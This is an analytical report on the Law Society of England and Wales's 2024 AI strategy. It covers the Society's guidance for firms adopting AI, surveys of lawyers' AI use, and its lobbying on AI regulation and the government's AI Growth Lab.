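# The Law Society of England and Wales's AI strategy: innovation, impact and integrity

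## What the strategy says and where it came from

The Law Society of England and Wales is the independent professional body for solicitors, the lawyers who handle most regulated legal work there. In autumn 2024 it published a short strategy for its own work on artificial intelligence (AI). The strategy centres on three long-term outcomes, called innovation, impact and integrity. Roughly, the Law Society wants firms and clients to benefit from AI, lawyers to have a say in how AI is regulated, and responsible use of AI to support the rule of law and access to justice.

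### What the Law Society can and cannot do

The Law Society dates from 1825 and has over 200,000 members, according to its *Annual report and business review*. It lobbies government for its members, advises them and publishes guidance, including practice notes. These notes describe good practice but are not binding, so a solicitor who ignores one on AI has not broken a rule by that alone. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), not the Law Society, sets and enforces conduct rules, and solicitors who breach them may be fined or lose the right to practise. The SRA regulates more than 210,000 solicitors and around 9,000 law firms, according to its *Business Plan and budget (November 2025 to October 2026)*.

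The two bodies are still linked despite this division. The SRA is part of the Law Society Group, and the Legal Services Act 2007 names the Law Society as the formal regulator of solicitors but requires it to leave regulation to an independent arm. Solicitors' annual practising fees fund both. The target for the year to October 2025 was £132m, of which £70.2m went to the SRA and £36.8m to the Law Society, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitors set to pay £38m towards Law Society's representative work*. The Law Society may spend its share only on purposes that the Act permits, such as law reform and practice advice. Lobbying on AI rules and guidance on AI tools seem to fit these purposes.

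With the SRA, though, the Law Society mostly acts as one more respondent to consultations, and the SRA makes the decisions. When the SRA proposed changes to how firms hold client money, the Law Society sent what Edgerley Harris (2025), in *Council Members Report Spring 2025*, called a "robust reply", and then waited for an answer. It also responded to the SRA's 2026–27 business plan, warning of "overreach, particularly in fast-evolving areas such as AI", as quoted in Today's Family Lawyer's *Law Society shares 'widespread and serious concerns' over SRA funding increase proposals*.

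The Legal Services Board (LSB) oversees all the legal regulators of England and Wales, including the SRA. After the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed, the LSB commissioned an independent review, which found that the SRA had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Law Society 'supports SRA's focus on core responsibilities' following Axiom Ince review*. By spring 2025 the LSB was preparing formal directions to the SRA, and Edgerley Harris expected that it might ask the Law Society's officers for comments first.

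Under the 2007 Act, only authorised people may carry out six kinds of work, called the reserved legal activities, which include conducting litigation and appearing as an advocate in court. Giving legal advice is not one of them, so a software company may sell it to the public without employing a solicitor. In that case, neither the SRA's conduct rules nor the Law Society's guidance applies to the company.

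### Earlier work on technology

The Law Society had been publishing on AI for six years before it had a strategy. In May 2018 it issued a report on AI and the profession, which it describes as examining AI's possible influence on legal processes, jobs and values. It published several more reports in 2019, which its *Artificial intelligence (AI) and lawtech* page still listed in February 2025. They covered the adoption of lawtech (technology that supports, supplements or replaces traditional ways of delivering legal services), the use of algorithms in the criminal justice system and, in September, "Technology, access to justice and the rule of law". Five years later, the strategy's integrity outcome named the same two public goods, access to justice and the rule of law. The Law Society also published a set of ethics principles for lawtech in 2021 and research on solicitors' attitudes to adopting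 lawtech in June 2023, a day after its response to the government's white paper on AI regulation. It presents the strategy as building on this "long-established work on data and technology".

### The launch and the text

The Law Society dates the strategy page 16 September 2024 and the announcement 17 October 2024, so the text was apparently ready a month before the announcement. By October, Richard Atkinson, a criminal defence solicitor, had just begun a year as president. The trade press covered the launch the same day. Sareen (2024), in *Law Society Backs AI, With A Focus On Ethics, Regulation*, described it as an effort to encourage innovation while protecting law firms and the public.

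The Law Society's *Artificial intelligence (AI) strategy* is about 400 words long. The Law Society says it worked with members to settle the three outcomes, but doesn't say how many members took part or what process it used. Tom Whittaker, of the law firm Burges Salmon, summarised the strategy soon after its publication and listed some narrower aims under each outcome that are not in the text of the strategy page. He may well have taken them from a diagram of the strategy that the Law Society also published.

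Under innovation, the goal is that "AI is used across the legal sector" and "in ways that benefit both firms and clients in legal service delivery". According to Whittaker's *Law Society sets new AI strategy*, the narrower aims are for firms to have medium-to-long-term strategies for AI and technology and to be able to adopt tools that suit their needs.

Under "impact", the Law Society wants the regulation of AI to be "effective", and it wants "the legal sector" to have helped shape it. Whittaker lists two aims here, that the profession helps to set global governance standards and, more modestly, that it understands the regulatory environment.

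The aim for integrity is more clumsily worded. It is that "the responsible and ethical use of AI" will at some point have "been used to support the rule of law and access to justice". This goes further than requiring solicitors to behave well with AI, because their good behaviour is also supposed to produce a public benefit. The narrower aims are similar: legal professionals should adopt technology appropriately to address legal need, and the sector should improve the provenance, availability and quality of its data.

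The Law Society also claims four roles for itself: bringing people together "at the highest level on legal issues", representing solicitors, guiding them through change, and leading the profession on ethics. All four suit a body without regulatory powers, since each depends on other people choosing to take part, listen or follow.

The strategy then lists three steps for "the next few months". The Law Society promised to continue to "influence, lead and shape" policy on AI for the legal sector, to expand its resources on the risks, challenges and ethics of AI, and to publish research on how AI affects particular areas of law and the members of its Sections, the groups that solicitors join according to their kind of practice. The first two steps extend work already under way. The Law Society's list of recent activity includes its response to the white paper, a guide to generative AI (AI that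 produces new text or images from patterns in its training data), meetings with members and others, webinars and online resources. The research is the newest promise and the easiest to check, since readers can see whether it has been published, but the press announcement does not mention it.

The strategy page and the announcement differ in other ways. The three outcomes are "overlapping themes" of equal standing on the page, but the Law Society told the press that integrity lay at the core of the strategy. The aim on the page is for the legal profession to be an authoritative voice on AI, while Atkinson's statement to the press used the words "we remain an authoritative voice", where "we" most naturally means the Law Society.

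The shift in subject matters most for the impact outcome, which credits influence to "the legal sector". The Law Society doesn't define this phrase, which could include barristers, large firms lobbying on their own account, and perhaps the regulators too. If ministers adopted a sensible AI rule after hearing only from a few City firms, the outcome would be met without any contribution from the Law Society. Yet the question the Law Society calls "key" to its AI work is how it can itself "make the most impact". Atkinson described impact more narrowly in *AI-powered law must make justice fair and equal for all*, an article for the newspaper City AM, as the Law Society working closely with government to regulate the use of AI in legal services properly. The sector-wide wording is probably a more realistic account of how rules get made, but it is a poor basis for measuring what the Law Society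 achieves.

### The strategy as a plan

All three outcomes describe an end state: AI is in use and doing good, the regulatory landscape is effective, and responsible use has served justice. The published text gives no way to tell whether that state has been reached. It contains no targets, measures or budget, and no deadlines beyond "the next few months". The Law Society does not appear to have published a fuller version, and the text that Practice Source's *UK Law Society announces new AI strategy* reproduced in November 2024 matches the page as it stood in January 2026. An internal plan with figures may exist, but members and outsiders have had no such figures to hold the Law Society to.

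The gap makes it hard to tell whether the outcomes have been met. Some firms were already using AI when the strategy was published in September 2024, and some of their clients presumably benefited, so on a generous reading the innovation outcome had already been met. If "across the legal sector" means every small high-street practice, it may never be. The impact outcome depends on what counts as "effective", and a regulatory landscape that suits a large commercial firm may not seem effective to a client with a complaint. Progress on the integrity outcome would be hard to attribute to responsible AI, because access to justice depends far more on legal aid, court capacity and fees than on anything a professional body does about software.

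The aims that Whittaker records are easier to measure. For example, a survey could count the firms with a medium-term technology strategy and repeat the count two years later. But the Law Society set no baseline or target for these aims.

In the strategy's defence, it was a short public statement of direction, not an operating plan, and the technology was moving fast. A numerical target for generative AI uptake set in 2024 might have looked outdated by April 2026, when the Law Society was publishing on agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human intervention). Broad outcomes stay relevant for longer, but almost any activity can count towards them, including activity that would have happened anyway, so it is hard to tell what the strategy caused. Any firm commitments would more naturally have appeared in the Law Society's annual and three-year plans.

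### Its place in the Law Society's wider planning

The strategy appeared as the Law Society was entering the last year of its 2022–25 corporate strategy, whose four objectives concerned the value of the profession, the justice system, the Law Society's own finances and its quality as an employer. AI had to fit under these existing objectives, and the *Business plan 2024/25* placed it under two of them. Under the objective on the profession, the Law Society committed to developing more practical resources on adopting AI. Under the justice objective, it committed to influencing the regulatory framework around "ethics, AI and the future landscape", so that solicitors could make the most of responsible technology.

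Those two items correspond fairly well to innovation and impact, but the plan matches integrity less closely. Ethics appears in the same line as regulation, and the entries on access to justice cover legal aid and civil justice reform without mentioning AI. The plan names neither the three outcomes nor the AI strategy. It commits to updating the reporting of key performance indicators but gives no figure for AI.

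Atkinson's programme for the year used language closer to the strategy's. In the Law Society's *Presidential year plan 2024/25*, the president promises to support resources that help members adopt AI and to ensure that the profession has "an authoritative voice" on the rules governing AI. Both commitments fall under the theme "Justice matters", and the plan does not mention the three outcomes either.

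The next corporate strategy made a larger change by putting technology first among its five missions. None of the four objectives in the 2022–25 strategy had mentioned it. The Law Society's Council, its elected governing body, held a two-day planning meeting in February 2025, and Edgerley Harris, a Council member, listed the effect on members of "emerging technologies, such as AI" among the four themes that emerged. *Corporate strategy 2025-2028* followed that November. The Law Society gives the pace of technological change and clients' expectations as its reasons for the technology mission. It does not cite the AI strategy, and Edgerley Harris does not mention it as an input either. Both documents probably reflect the same pressure, and there is no good evidence that the AI strategy led to the corporate strategy.

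The Law Society's *2025 year in review* sums up the technology mission as "supporting adoption, security, and ethical use of AI". Adoption is close to the old outcome of innovation, and ethical use is close to part of integrity, but security is new. The summary leaves out influence over AI rules, although a separate mission on growth includes a call for better regulation in general. Access to justice has its own mission. The contents of the old outcomes are now in effect spread over several headings that the Law Society chose for other reasons.

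The presidential plan for 2025/26, under Atkinson's successor Mark Evans, suggests that the three outcomes have little influence on priorities at the top of the organisation. Its themes are a profession fit for the future, championing members, and wellbeing. It does not mention AI, even in the part about the future, and its only undertaking on technology is that the president will hold the government to its own commitments. This is limited evidence of neglect, since the Law Society describes the plan as a supplement to the business plan and corporate strategy, and presidents tend to pick their own causes. For example, Brett Dixon, due to take over in October 2026, named disability inclusion as a key priority, according to Today's Conveyancer's *New Law Society president to have 'difficult conversations' about disability inclusion*.

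The Law Society still uses the three outcomes when it talks specifically about AI. When the government published an AI action plan for justice in July 2025, the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, called them "key pillars" of its approach in *New AI action plan for justice balances innovation and responsibility* (2025). They were still at the top of the Law Society's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and lawtech* page on 23 November 2026, but the list of resources below them had changed considerably. The reports of 2018 and 2019 were gone, and the guide to generative AI was dated 30 June 2026, where the previous year's list had dated it 20 May 2025. The strategy was still dated 16 September 2024.

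## Innovation: helping firms choose and use AI

Most of the resources on the Law Society's AI page, including guides, practice notes and research, support the innovation outcome. Events and webinars on AI and lawtech are also in development. The Law Society relies on persuasion because it knows of no duty on solicitors to use AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, said that professionals could face negligence claims for not using AI. According to Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, the Law Society responded in October that neither it nor the SRA had or planned any guidance on when solicitors should use AI.

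Small firms probably need the most help. The research company Thinks Insight & Strategy surveyed 138 firms with up to four partners and turnover of up to £400,000 for the SRA's *Sole practitioners’ and small firms’ use of technology and innovation* (2025). About half (51%) found it difficult to identify technology that met their needs, and 72% worried about investing in something that would quickly become outdated or non-compliant. According to the SRA's summary, participants wanted clear, impartial guidance on choosing technology, among other things. The Law Society now has two guides meant to provide this.

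### The generative AI guide

The Law Society first published its generative AI guide before the strategy, and updated it in September 2025 and June 2026. The current version, *Generative AI*, is a primer aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms. It contains a 14-point checklist and a separate sequence of steps for those firms.

The checklist starts with the tool's purpose and the result the firm wants. It then covers what data solicitors may type in, who owns the prompts and outputs, and whether the tool keeps the firm's material in a closed system or uses it to train models for others. The firm should also check its insurance, discuss its use of AI with clients, keep a record of inputs, outputs and errors, and verify what the tool produces.

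The Law Society's September 2025 version had 13 points. The June update adds one, which is to follow guidance from regulators and the courts. It also warns about "vibe-coded" legal applications, which people build with the help of generative AI and which may work well but handle data unsafely. Both versions quote a survey by LexisNexis, a legal information company, in which 95% of respondents expected generative AI to have a noticeable impact on the law.

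The steps for small firms cover choosing, using and giving up an AI tool. A firm decides what it needs the tool for, researches suppliers, asks others in the industry about them and considers buying jointly with similar firms. It then asks for a demonstration or trial, reads the terms on data and liability, and tries to agree a fixed price. After buying, it trains staff in the tool's use and ethics, decides what data may go in, and sets up a consistent way of checking its output. It reviews the tool periodically and keeps a plan for ending its use, including what happens to the firm's data.

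Some of this advice is usefully specific. The Law Society tells firms to run the trial apart from their other systems, test with fictional data, and never put confidential information into a free online tool. Other advice leaves the hard part to the firm. For example, the Law Society wants firms to agree on "what does 'good' look like?" before they buy, but doesn't suggest an acceptable error rate or number of test documents to start from. The advice to involve "IT, management and legal teams" is also of little use to a sole practitioner.

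### The buying guide

The Law Society's *Buying new technology* covers the purchase in more detail and applies to any technology, not just AI. According to Bristol Law Society's *The Law Society*, the Law Society wrote the guide in response to sustained feedback and requests from sole practitioners, small firms and small in-house teams that lacked procurement or IT support. That account does not mention the AI strategy.

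The Law Society (2026) launched the guide on 24 March and updated it on 20 November. Under the guide, a firm identifies its business need, chooses a type of technology, writes a brief, finds suppliers, negotiates a contract, embeds the tool and evaluates it. The Law Society provides templates for the needs assessment, brief, supplier interview and risk assessment, and offers a course in lawtech procurement. It warns firms to expect the process to take weeks rather than days.

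The Law Society also lists common mistakes, such as not consulting the staff who will use the tool or not asking who is liable for a supplier's subcontractors. It advises firms to avoid products that are likely to be obsolete within three to five years. Warning signs include no new version for a couple of years and no way to exchange data with other software. For AI tools, human checking must continue for as long as the firm uses them.

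A companion practice note, the Law Society's *How to use lawtech in your practice*, covers adoption more generally. Archived versions date from 2016 and 2020, so this kind of help long predates the strategy.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a firm's five solicitors review 40 supply contracts a month for business clients. Each review takes about 90 minutes, for a total of about 60 hours a month. The partners are considering an AI tool that flags missing and unusual clauses.

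They first consider whether they need a tool. Reading routine clauses takes up most of the 60 hours, so one could help. They would stop here if they had only four contracts a month, or if their existing document software had a suitable function. Next they decide on the type of technology. Ordinary comparison software would work if every client used the same template, but the contracts vary too much for that.

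In the brief, the partners set a limit of £500 a month and require the tool to work with their case management system. They interview three suppliers. One cannot say where its subcontractor stores documents, and another has not updated its product in two years, so the firm rejects both. If the third had failed too, the firm would have kept its current method.

The third supplier offers a trial, which the firm runs on 20 fictional contracts with faults planted by a solicitor. The partners decide beforehand to buy the tool only if it catches every missing liability cap and a review, including human checking, takes no more than an hour. Slow checking is a risk. In LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, an in-house legal leader complained that reviewing AI output can take as long as drafting the document oneself.

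The tool passes and saves 30 minutes a contract, or 20 hours a month. Before signing, the partners read the terms and ring their insurer. They would not sign if the supplier insisted on training its models on client documents or refused to delete them when the agreement ended, or if the insurer would not cover the work. They then train staff, limit the tool to supply contracts and name a solicitor to check each review. If spot checks showed colleagues accepting the output without reading it, the partners would suspend the tool.

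After six months, the average review takes 80 minutes because real contracts are messier than the fictional ones in the trial. The tool now saves under seven hours a month. If choosing it took 40 hours, the firm needs six months at this rate to recover that time, rather than the two expected from the trial, and it also has to pay the subscription. The firm may retrain its staff, or stop using the tool and have its data deleted.

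The Law Society's guides supply the questions for each of these steps, but the firm has to set all the pass marks itself.

### The study of agentic AI

The Law Society's *The future of agentic AI in legal practice* is a foresight study from April 2026. Ken Tombs, a retired government technology adviser, reviewed it for the Society for Computers and Law in *AI in legal practice* (2026). According to Tombs, the study combined interviews, international comparison and scenarios for 2035–2040. In one scenario, a licensed legal platform operates as a "quasi-firm".

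The researchers found no evidence that UK legal practices were using agentic AI, and the study describes its marketing as a "press release circus". Most products sold as agentic were generative AI that carried out set tasks, such as document review, under a lawyer's supervision.

This method suits a study of the future better than a count of present use. Interviews can show whether interviewees know of any agentic AI, but not how many firms have it. The Law Society had already said in its generative AI guide in September 2025 that the profession had no examples of agentic AI.

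The finding also depends on a narrow definition of agentic AI. The researchers separated AI agents, which use tools for narrow tasks, from agentic AI, which breaks a goal into parts, plans over a long period and coordinates several agents. The SRA requires a lawyer to stay "in the loop", so a firm that complies has little room to use AI that fits this definition. Tombs points out that more rigorous supervision makes the claim to autonomy less meaningful. The Law Society's generative AI guide repeats the finding but defines agentic AI more loosely, giving customer support that goes beyond pre-programmed answers as an example. Under that definition, the claim that no law firm uses agentic AI is much harder to believe.

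Other evidence also counts against a broad reading. In 2025 the SRA approved the firm Garfield.Law to provide regulated services purely through AI, according to the SRA's *In the news*. The firm's litigation assistant helps small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts, though it cannot propose case law. It may not plan freely enough to meet the study's definition, but it does more than help a solicitor draft. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, reported that fewer than 20% of law firms were implementing agentic systems and that half were planning or considering it. The figures are not specific to the UK, and a vendor has reason to use "agentic" broadly.

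By October 2026, Rose reported, the Law Society was advising solicitors that human oversight becomes "increasingly important" with AI agents and agentic AI. The April finding may well have been right about highly autonomous systems in UK firms, though there seems to be no later UK count to test it properly. But the finding is poor evidence that firms are not using simpler AI agents.

### The promised research on areas of law

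The agentic study covers the whole profession, whereas the strategy promised research on particular areas of law and on members of the Sections. The Law Society's list of AI resources contained no such report on 23 November 2026, more than two years after the promise. The closest item is an outlook for mid-sized firms from January 2026. In a Section's benchmarking survey, the Law Society also reports that AI spending has helped push up firms' IT costs. Neither is a study of how AI affects, say, family law or conveyancing. The public promise appears unmet, although the Sections may have circulated something privately.

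### How many lawyers use AI

Estimates of AI use vary widely, and most come from companies that sell AI to lawyers, though the SRA's research is the main exception. LexisNexis, which sells Lexis+ AI, published the figures in both *Two-thirds of UK Lawyers Now Use AI, Yet Firm Culture Slows Progress* (2025) and *Scaling up*. Clio, which also sells legal AI, produced *The 2026 Legal Insights Report* (2026), and the Law Gazette reported its main result.

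| Who ran the survey | Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks, for the SRA | Published June 2025 | 138 sole practitioners and small firms | 14% had adopted AI |
| LexisNexis | August 2025 | More than 700 UK legal professionals | 61% used generative AI at work |
| Clio | Published 2026 | 513 lawyers and legal staff in the UK and Ireland | 89% used AI tools in some capacity |
| LexisNexis | Mid-2026 | 543 UK legal professionals | 94% used AI, 74% at least weekly |

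The SRA's figure covers adoption by very small firms, while LexisNexis surveys individual lawyers, who may use a chatbot their firm did not buy. But Legal Futures' *Small law firms embracing AI as they move away from hourly billing* reports that Clio also commissioned an earlier poll of 500 solicitors, 82% of them at firms with 20 lawyers or fewer, in which 96% said their firm had adopted AI in some way. Firm size and timing seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14% and 96%. How the questions were worded and respondents recruited probably matters too, so no single figure for small firms is safe to quote.

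The Law Society has helped to spread an imprecise version of these numbers. Its *The legal sector needs clarity more than flexibility* (2026) states without a source that two-thirds of lawyers already use AI tools. The phrase almost certainly comes from the headline of LexisNexis's press release of September 2025, but the figure in the release is 61%, which is nearer three-fifths. LexisNexis got that figure from a survey in August 2025, according to its *Public sector lawyers face an AI culture clash*.

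A year later, in *Prompt, review, repeat*, the law firm DWF credited the 61% to "the Law Society's statistics" and wrote that the figure had been 46% "eight months ago", although the 46% dated from January 2025. Readers could easily have mistaken an old result from a software seller for a current one from their professional body.

### Whether the guidance helped

LexisNexis' *Fast law* reports that generative AI use rose from 11% in July 2023 to 41% in September 2024, so use was already growing rapidly before the strategy could have had any effect. The generative AI guide may have contributed, but the buying guide came out months after the survey behind the 61% figure. The Law Society does not appear to have published readership figures or compared firms that used its guides with firms that didn't. Cheap chatbots and competition between firms would probably have increased use anyway.

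Many lawyers were also adopting AI without the preparation that the Law Society recommends. *The AI Culture Clash* (Brown, 2025) reports that 49% of AI users in the August 2025 survey relied solely on general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Legal Support Network's *Will your best lawyers leave without AI?* reports that only 24% of lawyers said they had received appropriate AI training and 28% reported a clear, usable AI policy. The guidance either had not reached most firms or had not changed what they did.

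The share of lawyers who say AI is embedded in their organisation's strategy and operations is probably a better measure of progress than AI use, because it is close to one of the aims in Whittaker's summary, that firms should have medium-to-long-term AI strategies. LexisNexis put this share at 17% in August 2025 and 29% in mid-2026. In 2026 it was only 13% at small firms, the main audience for the guides, compared with 57% at large firms.

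The innovation outcome also requires clients to benefit, which figures on use don't measure. In 2025, 56% of private practice lawyers told LexisNexis that they had used the time AI saved them for more billable work, and 53% for a better work-life balance. Clients who pay by the hour save money only if the firm bills them for fewer hours. The Law Society told firms in October 2026 not to bill for the time a task would have taken without AI, as Rose reported, but clients on fixed fees benefit only if the firm cuts its price or improves its service. Few clients can tell whether they have benefited, since only 7% of those in Clio's survey recalled their lawyer disclosing the use of AI, according to the Law Gazette.

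Lawyers have also become more worried about errors as they use AI more. The share concerned about inaccurate or fabricated output rose from 57% at the start of 2024 to 83% in mid-2026 (Hilborne, 2026, *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors*). The SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, 2026, *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI*). That is few for the whole profession, but it includes only cases that someone noticed and reported.

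## Impact: lobbying on AI rules

The Law Society pursues the impact outcome by trying to persuade those who make AI rules, mostly through responses to official consultations. Its *AI and lawtech* lists ten responses on AI and related technology between June 2023 and January 2026, eight of them after the strategy's launch. Law Society staff also give evidence to Parliament. In October 2024 Richard Miller, its head of justice, told a House of Lords committee that automated translation could help in the courts but raised questions of accuracy, privacy and bias. The Law Society also issues press statements, meets ministers and sends representatives to working groups.

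It is hard to tell how much this lobbying achieves. When a decision matches a Law Society request, the government may have planned it already, or many other bodies may have asked for the same thing. A change of position after the request would be better evidence, especially if the decision-maker attributes the change to consultation responses.

### The 2023 white paper

In its 2023 white paper, the government proposed that existing regulators apply common principles to AI in their own sectors. In its response that June, the Law Society asked for a clear line between the tasks and decisions that people must handle and those they may delegate to technology. Without one, a solicitor might not know, for instance, whether AI may only draft a settlement offer or may also decide the amount. The Law Society argued that this would let lawyers benefit fully from AI while ensuring that someone remained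 accountable.

According to a summary by Macfarlanes, a law firm that worked on the response, the response also supported sector regulators, backed by firm legislation on high-risk uses and dangerous capabilities. It called for urgent regulation on who is liable for an AI system's output, and for definitions that match international ones.

The government kept sector regulators in charge. At ministers' request, the LSB published its approach to AI in April 2024, according to the LSB's *Ongoing work*. Leaving AI to sector regulators suited the Law Society, but the white paper had already proposed it, so it is not evidence of the Law Society's influence. The legislation the Law Society wanted did not follow. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, contained no dedicated AI bill, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).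 The Law Society also did not get the clear line it wanted on oversight, and in January 2026 it was still asking whether lawyers must always oversee AI.

### Requests in 2024 and 2025

In some later submissions, the Law Society asked for practical help. In November 2024, responding to the government's plans for an industrial strategy, it sought AI training through a new skills levy, support with cybersecurity, and grants and schemes to help small and medium-sized law firms with lawtech. The government published the strategy in mid-2025. Edgerley Harris (2025) wrote in that autumn's *Council Members Report* that ministers had taken up many of the Law Society's requests, including help with digital skills, cybersecurity and technology adoption by smaller businesses.

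This is the Law Society's best claim to influence on economic policy, though it comes from a member of its own Council. The measures would help all kinds of small businesses, so other trade bodies very likely asked for them too. Edgerley Harris mentions no grants for law firms.

In January 2025 the Law Society commented on AI Management Essentials, a government tool that helps organisations, particularly smaller ones, manage AI. It asked for clearer questions, a risk section that covered clients' requirements and financial effects, and better advice on communication. The Law Society has not reported whether the government made these changes.

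Other submissions concerned the law itself. In February 2025 the Law Society responded to a proposal to let developers train AI on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Solicitors have interests on both sides, since they use AI and own copyright in what they write. The Law Society asked for penalties for developers who ignored an opt-out, standard ways to register opt-outs, more transparency from developers and a compensation fund for owners. It also wanted developers to be free to train on some public material, such as companies' annual reports.

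By June the government had decided to explore alternatives to a blanket opt-out, and the Law Society welcomed this. But most of the Society's requests would have made an opt-out system work better, and it lists no request to replace the system. The government's decision seems to have coincided with the Society's interests more than it reflected the Society's proposals.

In April 2025 the Law Society responded to the Ministry of Justice on computer evidence in criminal trials. Ministers were reconsidering the rules after the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which unreliable computer evidence contributed to wrongful convictions. The Law Society called for regular review of the systems that produce evidence, and for disclosure of their technical standards and performance. It also questioned the ministry's definition, which covers evidence that software generates but not evidence that it only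 captures or records. A doorbell video would presumably fall outside the definition, but a video that the camera's software has sharpened is a less clear case. The Law Society wanted experts to settle the wording. It has not reported a decision from the ministry.

The government published its AI action plan for justice in July 2025. The Law Society responded by asking the government to create a free AI tool that would help people understand problems such as divorce or a housing dispute and direct them to support, much as NHS 111 does for health. The request came too late to shape the plan. The following June, the Law Society welcomed three government AI initiatives, but none of them was such a tool.

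### The AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for evidence on an AI Growth Lab, an economy-wide regulatory sandbox where products could be tested under supervision, with relaxed or adapted rules. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) proposes that Parliament give ministers the power to set up a sandbox for a particular innovation, such as agentic AI in professional services, and to suspend or change specified rules for a limited time. Each participating firm would need a licence with its own safeguards, and the Lab could stop a trial at any point. If a trial went well, ministers or regulators could make the rule change permanent.

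DSIT argued that some rules are needlessly based on the assumption that a person will do the work, and that reforming them usually takes years. It cited an earlier survey in which 60% of responding businesses called regulation a barrier to adopting AI. After analysing examples from legal services and planning, it suggested that removing unnecessary legal barriers in those and other sectors could be worth billions of pounds by 2035. Both figures are weak evidence about solicitors, because the survey covered businesses in general and DSIT gave no workings for its estimate.

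DSIT also proposed "red lines", protections that no trial could remove. These would include consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. DSIT did not name client confidentiality or legal professional privilege, the rule that lets clients withhold communications with their lawyers from opponents.

The Law Society replied in January 2026 that firms needed clarity, not deregulation. It made five requests:

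- clear guidance on how existing professional rules apply to AI
- preservation of client protections, including confidentiality and privilege
- retention of reserved legal activities for regulated professionals
- protection for consumers, and for standards of legal advice, in technology aimed at the public
- strong oversight and transparency in any sandbox for legal services

The Law Society also wanted Parliament to oversee any change to legal regulation and preferred a lab led by the SRA to one run by central government.

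The Law Society's evidence came largely from law firms. According to Legal Futures' *Clients demanding AI chatbots to "circumvent lawyers"*, large firms reported that clients were asking for chatbots trained on their own case files so that they would not have to ask a lawyer every question. The firms did not know whether providing such a chatbot without a lawyer's oversight would comply with their professional duties. They were also unsure whether they had to anonymise client data before entering it into an AI tool. Anonymising the data could take as much time as the tool saved. Few clients wanted weaker confidentiality, and the firms mainly wanted to know what the duty of confidentiality required.

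Some independent evidence supports the Law Society. In 2020, before generative AI became common, the LSB found that culture held back innovation in legal services more than regulation did, and that the main regulatory obstacles were "soft" ones, such as finding one's way around the system. The SRA told DSIT that firms worried about confidentiality, privilege, insurance and liability, and that its own rules and waivers already allowed some flexibility.

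But clearer rules would not remove every barrier. If the SRA said that a lawyer must check each of the chatbot's answers, firms would understand the rule but still be unable to offer what their clients want. In April 2025 the SRA gave solicitors employed by a company called Valla a two-year waiver for AI-assisted claims management. This shows that the SRA can make exceptions, but also that at least one AI service needed one. The Law Society's statement that existing professional regulations "are not a barrier to AI development" is therefore too strong.

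Guidance is also a poor way to settle liability. The Law Society asked whether the solicitor, the firm, the developer or the insurer is responsible if AI gives harmful legal advice. The SRA can tell solicitors what they owe their clients, but it can't decide how a court would divide the loss between a firm and its software supplier. In 2023 the Law Society wanted regulation on this point, but by 2026 it was asking for guidance on existing rules.

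### Reserved work and the Law Society's interests

The Legal Services Board is more willing than the Law Society to reconsider the list of reserved legal activities. According to the Law Gazette, its chief executive, Richard Orpin, said in 2026 that AI was "blurring the boundaries between regulated and unregulated legal advice" and that the case for a review was growing. Orpin also cited the 2025 Mazur judgment, which left firms unsure how far unauthorised staff could carry out reserved work such as litigation.

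This was a change of emphasis. Earlier work for the LSB had found the justification for the reserved activities inconsistent, but LSB staff saw no "strong case" for a large-scale review without wider legislative reform, according to Legal Futures' *Reserved activities set to stay as they are for now*. Orpin did not announce a review either, or say whether the list should be shorter or longer. A review could open probate to software companies, but it could also bring some AI advice under regulation for the first time.

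The Law Society has an obvious interest in the answer, because reservation limits the competition its fee-paying members face. Its warnings about risks to the public may be sincere and still protect solicitors' incomes.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain the Law Society's position. The Society was prepared to work with a sandbox, and none of its five requests would add to the list of reserved activities. A body concerned only with its members' incomes might have asked Parliament to reserve legal advice, which would have shut out many more competitors.

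The Law Society's main defence is that regulation protects clients. It pointed out that an unregulated chatbot company doesn't have to guarantee confidentiality or avoid conflicts of interest, and that ordinary consumers often can't judge the quality of legal advice. Research for the LSB supports much of this. According to the Law Gazette, a review of existing standards found that people who use AI through a regulated firm have professional oversight and established routes to redress, while those who use an AI legal tool directly may have no equivalent protection. Of the standards the reviewers identified, 58% were non-binding guidance with no means of enforcement.

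In a second study for the LSB, consumers insisted on human oversight and on accountability for harm, according to Legal Futures' *LSB exposes "expectation-reality gap" with legal AI*. About three-quarters also thought AI would make legal services more affordable and accessible, but the researchers warned that human oversight might be hard to combine with low prices.

This is good evidence that clients need protection, but weaker evidence for keeping the present list of reserved activities. Legal advice is not reserved, so keeping the list would not stop the kind of chatbot that worries the Law Society. Parliament could let an AI company do probate work on condition that it carried insurance, kept clients' information confidential and answered complaints. The case for reservation is strongest where mistakes are hard to undo, as when a litigant misses a court deadline, and weakest for people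 who can't afford a solicitor and may otherwise get no help.

### What the government and the LSB did

On 8 June 2026 the UK government launched a more modest lab than it had proposed. *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* describes an advisory sandbox, in which regulators explain how existing rules apply to new products. Legal services was the first sector covered. The SRA, the LSB, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, support the lab. Participants get no exemptions, and taking part does not count as regulatory approval. Applications had opened by 3 August (UK government, 2026).

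The advisory Lab comes close to the Law Society's first request. In one of the government's examples, a large law firm wants to build an AI tool from its client files but doesn't know what it must do before training on them. According to Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government's first AI Growth Lab*, the firm could put its questions to three regulators together instead of separately. The SRA also issued guidance and a warning notice on AI in 2026.

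The Lab changes no rules, so confidentiality, privilege and the reserved activities stay as they were. The four regulators provide some of the oversight that the Law Society wanted, but the SRA, which had lobbied to lead the Lab, does not run it alone. The request for protection in consumer technology remains largely unmet because the Lab sets no standards for tools sold to the public.

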